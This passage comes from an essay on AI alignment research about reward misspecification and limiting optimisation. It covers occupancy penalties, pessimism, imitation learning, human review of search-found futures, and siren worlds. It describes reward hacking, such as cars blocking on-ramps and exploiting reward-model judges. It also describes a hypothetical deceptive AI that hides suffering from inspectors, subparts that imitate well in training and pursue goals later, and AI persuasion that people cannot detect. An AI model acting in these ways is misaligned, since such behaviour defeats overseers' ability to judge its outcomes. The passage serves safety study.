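*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a stricter penalty. It assumes, in line with the argument's first premise, that someone who writes a reward has a typical range of behaviour in mind and picks a reward that works within that range. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as the cars drive much as people do. When self-driving cars optimise average speed, they block the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely, and the drivers on the ramps never reach their destinations.

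Their theorem concerns a proxy that has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. It applies to any new policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does:

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The two $\sigma$s are standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much more often the new policy does things than the base policy did, averaged over what the new policy does. If the bracket is positive, true reward must have risen.

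For quantilizers, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the correlation is high. For a single decision, a quantilizer has a $\chi^2$ of $1/q - 1$. If the scores are normally distributed, taking the top 10% raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, and the guarantee holds if the correlation is above 0.81. Taking the top 1% raises the average by 2.67 standard deviations, but the correlation has to be above 0.96. An improvement is still possible below these thresholds.

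The chi-squared divergence also distinguishes the two changes that looked alike before, since it is about 2.8 for picking the best of seven answers and about 10,000 for raising the one-in-a-million outcome to 10%.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change to address the problem of many small steps. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation. Theirs compares how often the policies end up in each situation, which they call occupancy. In a diabetes simulation, the proxy reward prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every action looks normal, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this drift, which a penalty on actions mostly misses.

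The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best of several penalty strengths for each kind of penalty. Higher numbers are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.94 |
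| Best penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | same as above |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was much worse than doing nothing. The best occupancy penalty achieved more than four fifths of the available improvement on the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about a fifth on the pandemic task, where the best policy was probably much less like the base policy. Choosing the best penalty strength also requires knowing the true reward, and a developer with only a proxy doesn't know it. In the chatbot test, a large reward model served as the "true" reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because a strong enough optimiser could exploit that model too.

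Other results for chatbots are less encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a language model against a smaller judge and assessing it with a stronger one. The model exploited the smaller judge in much the same way with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 as with no penalty. In 2022, Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. Both results are consistent with the table above if a penalty mainly works like stopping training earlier. It would then prevent a collapse, as it did for Laidlaw and colleagues, without improving the best attainable result.

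*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage a proxy can do but does not correct the proxy. It adds that some recent large training runs succeeded without the penalty, including one that used fixed rules as the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that developers of some recent models left it out.

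One alternative is to correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its repaired reward is never worse than the reference policy. Another is to use a better measure of how far answers depart from familiar ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises unusual patterns in the reward model's internal representation of the answers rather than unusual wording, which leaves the policy freer to change how it writes. This measure of familiarity is also learned, and it helps only if the representation keeps the features that separate good answers from bad ones.

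### Pessimism about uncertain scores

A penalty for departing from a base policy lowers the score of every unusual answer, including those the reward model could score accurately. Pessimism lowers an answer's score only where the reward estimate is uncertain. For example, developers can train several reward models and reduce an answer's score when their estimates differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to best-of-$N$ selection by estimating a range for each answer's true reward and picking the answer with the highest lower bound.

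*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several versions of pessimism from one formula. If an answer's reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pessimistic score is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. A weaker penalty therefore calls for more pessimism.

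In the trick-answer example, the good answer scored 0.62 and the trick answer 0.64. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.02 for the good answer and 0.1 for the trick answer, because few people have rated anything like the trick answer. The pessimistic scores are then about 0.62 and 0.54, so the good answer ranks higher. But the trick answer scored well because raters rewarded an irrelevant feature. If they do so consistently, reward models trained on their judgements will all give the trick answer similar scores, and its standard deviation may also be only 0.02. Its pessimistic score is then about 0.64, which ranks it above the good answer.

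Pessimism therefore corrects errors that come from a lack of data, but not errors that are common to all the data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models sometimes made the same mistakes. Pessimism is also less reliable under a strong search, which favours answers whose uncertainty has been underestimated.

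*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a more direct sign of unfamiliarity. One network learns to predict another's output, and its prediction error, which should be larger for unfamiliar answers, serves as the penalty. In a simplified mathematical model, this penalty gives best-of-$N$ selection an advantage that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$. The model assumes that the reward weights every relevant feature correctly and errs only by also responding to irrelevant ones, so the result doesn't cover rewards that give relevant features the wrong weight.

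### Copying people instead of maximising a score

All these methods start from ordinary behaviour and let an optimiser make limited improvements to it. Developers could instead make ordinary behaviour itself the target. This goal differs from maximising a similarity score, though the two may sound alike.

Suppose people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A program that maximises its resemblance to the typical answer always says "yes". An imitation learner assigns a probability to each thing a person might do next, and training improves those probabilities by comparing them with what people did. Its average loss is lowest when it assigns "yes" a probability of exactly 70%. Many futures, including the wax figure, can match a picture perfectly, but only one set of probabilities matches human behaviour perfectly, so an imitator gains nothing by finding something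 more extreme than what people do.

In practice no imitator is perfect. If one does something inhuman once in a million decisions, its loss is only about 0.000001 higher than a perfect imitator's, so training would hardly correct it. But the imitator's goal doesn't favour that action, so its frequency stays at about one in a million. A maximiser that mistakenly scored the action slightly above the alternatives would take it whenever it could.

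Cohen and Hutter use this difference to argue, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards imitating people well.

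Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, which they restate in their own words. David Krueger's is the closest to the argument about imagined futures. He objects that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve this goal as a person would". If the examples fit both rules, an imitator might learn the simpler one and pursue the goal in ways no person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the examples don't fit both. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first take over the world to make sure it turns out well, and a system capable of taking over the world could surely tell the two rules apart.

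They also consider an objection adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that part of the imitator might develop its own goals, imitate people well during training, and act on those goals later. They reply that such a part would contribute nothing to the imitation except allowing it to go ahead, so further training would probably gradually remove the part or repurpose it. They don't claim that this is conclusive, since it depends on how developers build the system. Gwern Branwen objects that a system might continue a story in which an AI takes over the world. They answer that a human author could describe such a plan only vaguely, so a faithful imitation would not contain one that works.

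Cohen and Hutter's case is good for a system that only imitates, in situations like those in its data, but weaker in situations no person has been in. People may have failed to gain total control because they lacked the means, and a system that runs in a million copies at high speed might have those means. The records can't show what a person would do in that position, so an imitator would have to guess. Their point about extinction still applies there, because most people would not want everyone to die, whatever means they had, but their point about control applies less.

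The case also weakens if developers generate many imitated plans and carry out the highest-scoring one. With N candidates, this can make a plan up to N times more likely than under imitation alone, so the protection is like a quantilizer's. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. Their argument doesn't directly apply to most current chatbots, which begin as imitators of human text and then go through reinforcement learning.

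### Agents that don't look for the highest score

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks much of the difficulty comes from imagining an agent that searches for whatever an evaluator rates highest. He agrees that such an agent would exploit any imperfect evaluator and doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that withstands the search. But he thinks an intelligent agent doesn't have to work this way.

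Turner asks the reader to imagine a mother who wants her child to take school seriously. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. This works only if the highest-rated plan the child can think of involves hard work, and some clever deception might earn a better rating. Or she could make the child care about working hard. The child would then use that value to decide what to do and what to think about next, and would have no reason to look for plans that only appear to involve hard work. In his view, a value influences decisions in certain situations, and the agent never searches for the plan that would activate it most strongly. A value can therefore be imperfect in many ways without failing, much as two people with somewhat different ideas of a good education can both do well at school.

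He also thinks a reflective agent would choose to avoid such searches. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that imagining a brilliant manipulator in detail might persuade it to do something that produces no diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. It may sometimes overrate a plan, but it doesn't search for plans it would overrate.

If Turner is right, the argument's third premise is false for such agents, because they don't select by a score alone. The second premise may also be false, since they consider only the plans that their values and experience lead them to think of. People normally plan this way too, and a person with slightly odd values rarely does anything monstrous as a result.

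Critics reply that a capable agent's plans must still come from strong selection, or they would not work so well. If the agent chooses among only three plans, the selection happened when it came up with those three. One critic thinks an agent would be safer for a while if it limited itself to plans similar to ones people have tried before. But people will eventually want new kinds of plans, and the problem will then return.

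The same critic points out that an agent can fail without fooling itself. If people sometimes reward it during training for producing pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, the agent may come to value the pictures. Pursuing them would then be no mistake by its own standards. Turner replies that the alternative is worse, because an agent that wants high ratings won't make diamonds even if its evaluator truly cares about diamonds, while an agent that values diamonds will.

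Both can be right, because they discuss different errors. Turner gives a good reason to think that an agent need not search for flaws in its own values. But those values may still differ from a person's, and an agent that very skilfully pursues slightly wrong values may bring about futures the person never considered. How bad those futures are depends partly on how widely the agent searches for ways to get what it values. In the train-yard study, the program guided by past experience missed fewer good moves when it searched more, so developers who want better plans would be tempted to let such an agent search widely.

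## Asking the person about the futures the search finds

Limiting the search leaves the specification's errors in place, but developers could also try to remove them. They could run a strong search in simulation, where nothing is at stake, show a person the highest-scoring futures, and correct the specification wherever the person disagrees with the scores. The person would then consider some futures they would never have imagined on their own.

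With the burning-building table, the search would first propose flinging the mother's body out of the Solar System, then the desert island, then the gas explosion. The user would mark down all three, and the search would then propose the fireman.

### Letting the search choose the questions

Asking about the futures the search finds uses the person's time far better than asking about random ones. In the earlier example, one future in a million is bad but outscores the rest. A person would have to examine about three million random futures for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. A program can score three million futures and show the person only the highest-scoring one, with the same chance of exposing the fault.

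Under ideal conditions, repeated questions guarantee that the search won't end in a disaster, as long as the person has judged at least one decent future. Suppose the number of futures is finite, and after each answer the developers replace that future's score with its true value. They stop when the highest-scoring future is one the person has already judged. That future must be at least as good as every other one the person has judged, because all of these now have correct scores and none is higher. The search may still miss a better future that the specification underrates.

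The guarantee depends on the person's answers matching true value and on the test search covering everything the eventual optimiser can reach. Meeting it could also take an enormous number of questions, so practical methods train a reward model that generalises from each answer.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, called ReQueST. It first uses recorded behaviour to train a model of how an environment responds to actions. It then uses that model to synthesise trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of reward models learns from the labels, the program synthesises new trajectories, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts on the learned reward only after this cycle ends.

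Each trajectory $\tau$ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is its likelihood under the environment model and $\lambda$ controls how realistic it has to be. The method uses four versions of $J$, which favour different trajectories:

- those on which the reward models disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the models overrate
- those with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
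- those least like the trajectories already labelled

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a square map without entering a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right. The initial demonstrations passed through neutral points and ended in the goal, further up and to the right, so the reward models extrapolated that going further in that direction was better. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore led to the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the models' error before any agent had acted on it. The final agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from real behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

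The advantage depended on the test differing from training. When the agent started in the same place in both, ReQueST did no better than learning from real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. A car-racing game was an exception, because ordinary driving produced too few examples of leaving the road.

In the navigation task, the method had to be free to propose unrealistic trajectories to find the trap, but in the racing game it worked best when every trajectory was physically feasible. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find unfamiliar scenes hard to interpret, so the futures most worth asking about may be the ones people are least able to judge. The experiments could not measure this difficulty because the "user" was a program that always gave the correct label. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might be unable to evaluate complex behaviour, such as managing a public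 transit system, and suggest giving the user AI help.

### Newer versions

Later methods change what the person sees and what they are asked about it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward. The method trains an agent on that reward, and the person chooses between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy. The method then uses these choices to learn a correction to the reward, and the process repeats. In one test, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could visit a spot from which they all appeared to be watered. The corrected rewards led to better behaviour than the reference policy in all four tests, again with simulated answers.

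The method is guaranteed to do no worse than the reference policy only once the agent's behaviour has stopped changing between rounds, and only if the answers are error-free for every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce. In the diabetes simulation, the results eventually got worse when the repaired reward was optimised for longer than during the repair process. This would be expected if the questions expose only errors that the search used to choose them can find.

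A simulated search can also go wrong because the simulator is inaccurate. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one imagined agent reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go round it. A person asked which did better may choose the first, and so reward an error in the simulator. The *RENEW* method asks which looks more realistic and uses the answers to correct the simulator. For mazes of ten squares by ten, 1,600 simulated comparisons raised the accuracy of the simulator's predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Learning a simulator from comparisons alone took about a million of them to match what a model could learn from a thousand observed steps.

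Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real users in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They consider ReQueST's repeated searches too slow and too demanding of the user. In their method, the user drives a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately making some dangerous mistakes. The user then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. Choices made for safety count for more in training. They report that generating clips this way took much less computing time than other methods. Asking for reasons could make the car safer in deployment, though sometimes with worse performance or less safety in another respect.

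The drawback of this saving is that the user must once again think of the futures. That matters little in a racing game, where the dangers are grass, potholes and other cars, but it would matter for a goal whose worst outcomes don't occur to anyone. *PRIMT* (2025) instead uses language models to invent the alternatives, altering a few steps of a recorded attempt to produce worse versions for comparison.

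### Futures that pass inspection

All these methods treat the person's verdict as correct. Stuart Armstrong objected in 2014 that a strong enough search will find futures where the verdict is wrong. The siren worlds mentioned in the first section come from this objection.

Armstrong asks the reader to imagine a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but can only design future worlds and choose which ones to show people, each with a plan for bringing it about. It answers every question honestly, the plans work, and people decide whether to go ahead. Armstrong expects it to present a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides horrific suffering somewhere too complicated for people to find. Such a world might look strange and slightly wrong at first, but also seem to contain something worth understanding. The longer people studied it, the more they would feel they were learning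 about their own values, and each doubt would become another reason to admire it.

People examine a world using what Armstrong calls their *inspection criteria*. These include their values, how they follow up first impressions, the measures they use to summarise what they see, and any strategies for finding out what is really going on. However thorough these criteria are, they are much simpler than a whole world, so people can miss things.

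The evil AI is only there to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, an unrestricted search for worlds that do well on inspection can find one even if nobody designed it. Armstrong concedes that siren worlds may be rarer than good ones, since it is probably easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and hide it. He is more worried about *marketing worlds*, which are optimised to impress the inspector but hide nothing in particular. A world full of puppets that spend their days announcing their happiness in case somebody is watching could get a higher rating than a world of really happy people, who don't do this.

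If developers follow a summary score with an automated test and then a human inspection, the search will still look for futures that do well on all three. The guarantee above then applies to verdicts instead of scores, so the process ends with the future that has the best verdict, whatever its true value.

Armstrong is right about an unlimited search, but extra checks help against a limited one. Suppose each of three checks wrongly passes one bad future in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent. Then only one bad future in a billion passes all three. A search through a thousand bad futures would almost certainly find none that pass, while a search through a trillion would find about a thousand.

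### Choosing among fewer worlds

Armstrong proposes optimising less. One option is to decide what counts as acceptable and pick at random among the acceptable worlds, which resembles quantilizing. Another is to compare only a few worlds. However, a thousand random worlds would probably include neither a marketing world nor a good one, and he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion.

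He therefore prefers worlds that depend on realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future, such as which charities to support or which of 25 AIs to switch on, lead to $2^{25}$ worlds, or about 33 million. That is few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. Because people picked the decisions for their importance, some of the worlds are likely to be acceptable. This works only if none of the AIs is optimising for the inspectors' approval, which may be hard to ensure now that developers routinely train AI systems on human approval.

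A commenter thought Armstrong's argument was missing a step. Let $B$ be the criteria people can apply and $A$ what they truly want. The world with the highest $B$ is probably not the one with the highest $A$, but that doesn't make it worse than a random acceptable world. If $B$ is the best available estimate of $A$, the world with the highest $B$ still seems the best choice. Even if $A$ and $B$ were completely unrelated among acceptable worlds, that world would be no worse on average than a random acceptable one.

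Armstrong's first answer was that a world with the highest possible $B$ probably diverts effort from $A$, just as the world with the most bananas is likely to contain no apples. His second answer was about rarity, and supposed that one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world, which always ranks first if the search finds it. The table uses his figures to give the chances for searches of different sizes.

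| Worlds compared | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance of finding a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{100}$ | 63% | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| $10^{102}$ | almost 100% | 1 in $10^{18}$ |
| $10^{119}$ | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| $10^{121}$ | almost 100% | 99.995% |

A search of about $10^{102}$ worlds is therefore nearly ideal. Someone else in the discussion suggested taking the first acceptable world, which is even safer but gives up the chance to choose among several.

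The rarity argument explains why a smaller search can be better, but it assumes that the highest-rated worlds are bad, which the commenter had questioned. Armstrong's case therefore depends on the bananas example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features gives it some support. If lowering something that inspectors can't detect frees resources for impressing them, the search will keep lowering it. How much people lose this way depends on how much of what they value is undetectable, and neither side offered an estimate. Nobody knows how rare any of these worlds are either, so nobody can calculate a safe size for a search.

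### How well judgement withstands persuasion

No experiment has asked people to inspect whole futures, but there is now good evidence on the related question of how well people resist an AI system that is trying to convince them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The experts in the title were among the human persuaders, and they included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

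In the first experiment, the debaters helped choose ten positions on UK policy and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. When the AI systems had to write at human speed and length, they were only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Their advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

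People could hardly tell whether the claims were true, which is the result most relevant to inspection. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone inspecting a future could therefore insist on short reports and wait months before approving anything. But Armstrong's point applies to these rules too, because a search could look for futures that make a lasting impression in a short report.

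The study may understate the danger. The AI systems were following instructions to persuade, but nobody had picked their messages from millions of candidates for persuasiveness. They also had to change opinions on familiar issues, whereas an inspector may have no prior opinion about an unfamiliar future. On the other hand, the people in the study were survey participants whose job was not to find mistakes, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test trained inspectors who could look up each claim. The results are a good reason not to rely on one person's impression of a well-presented future, but they are much weaker evidence about how a careful team with time and tools would perform.

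### Specifying the judge instead of the outcome

If an actual person's verdict is too easy to influence, the specification could refer to the verdict the person would reach under better conditions. The simplest version, which Yudkowsky suggests in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, is to tell a genie "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". He thinks this is safe only with a genie that shares all of the user's standards of judgement, and such a genie wouldn't need to be told anything.

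In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define the idea formally, under the name *indirect normativity*. The definition begins with a mathematical model of a particular person, fitted to data about them. In an imagined setting with vast amounts of time and computing power, the modelled person can think, run experiments and consult copies of themselves. At the end they write down a utility function, which the AI's goal is to maximise. The process would take far too long to run, so the AI instead reasons about what the result would probably be, as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write out.

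This deals with two of the difficulties. The person no longer has to consider the right futures in advance, because the definition covers whatever the search finds, including explosions and wormholes. Manipulating or silencing the real person also gains nothing. The Outcome Pump's falling beam avoided a penalty on button presses, but it would not avoid a penalty on futures the user would have regretted on full reflection, because it doesn't change what the user would have thought.

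The difficulty is now in defining the judge. The designers have to decide which data identify the person, what the imagined setting is like, and how long the thinking lasts. A model that matches the person in ordinary situations might behave differently after a thousand years alone with a computer. The designers can picture only a few of the ways this might go, so they are again evaluating a specification from a small sample. The small sample may matter less here, because a judge who is thinking clearly can notice a fault in the set-up and allow for it, unless the fault has damaged the judge's thinking.

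Siren worlds can also arise within the definition of the utility function. Armstrong got the idea for them from Christiano's proposal, in which the imagined person has enough computing power to search through possible worlds for the best one. If the person searches without limits and approves what looks most attractive, the utility function they write down could favour a siren world. To avoid this, they would have to know about the danger and search cautiously.

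An AI can act only on its estimate of what the judge would say. That estimate might come from a model trained on real people's verdicts on futures that people have seen. A strong search could exploit the errors in the estimate, so developers would still need to limit the search.
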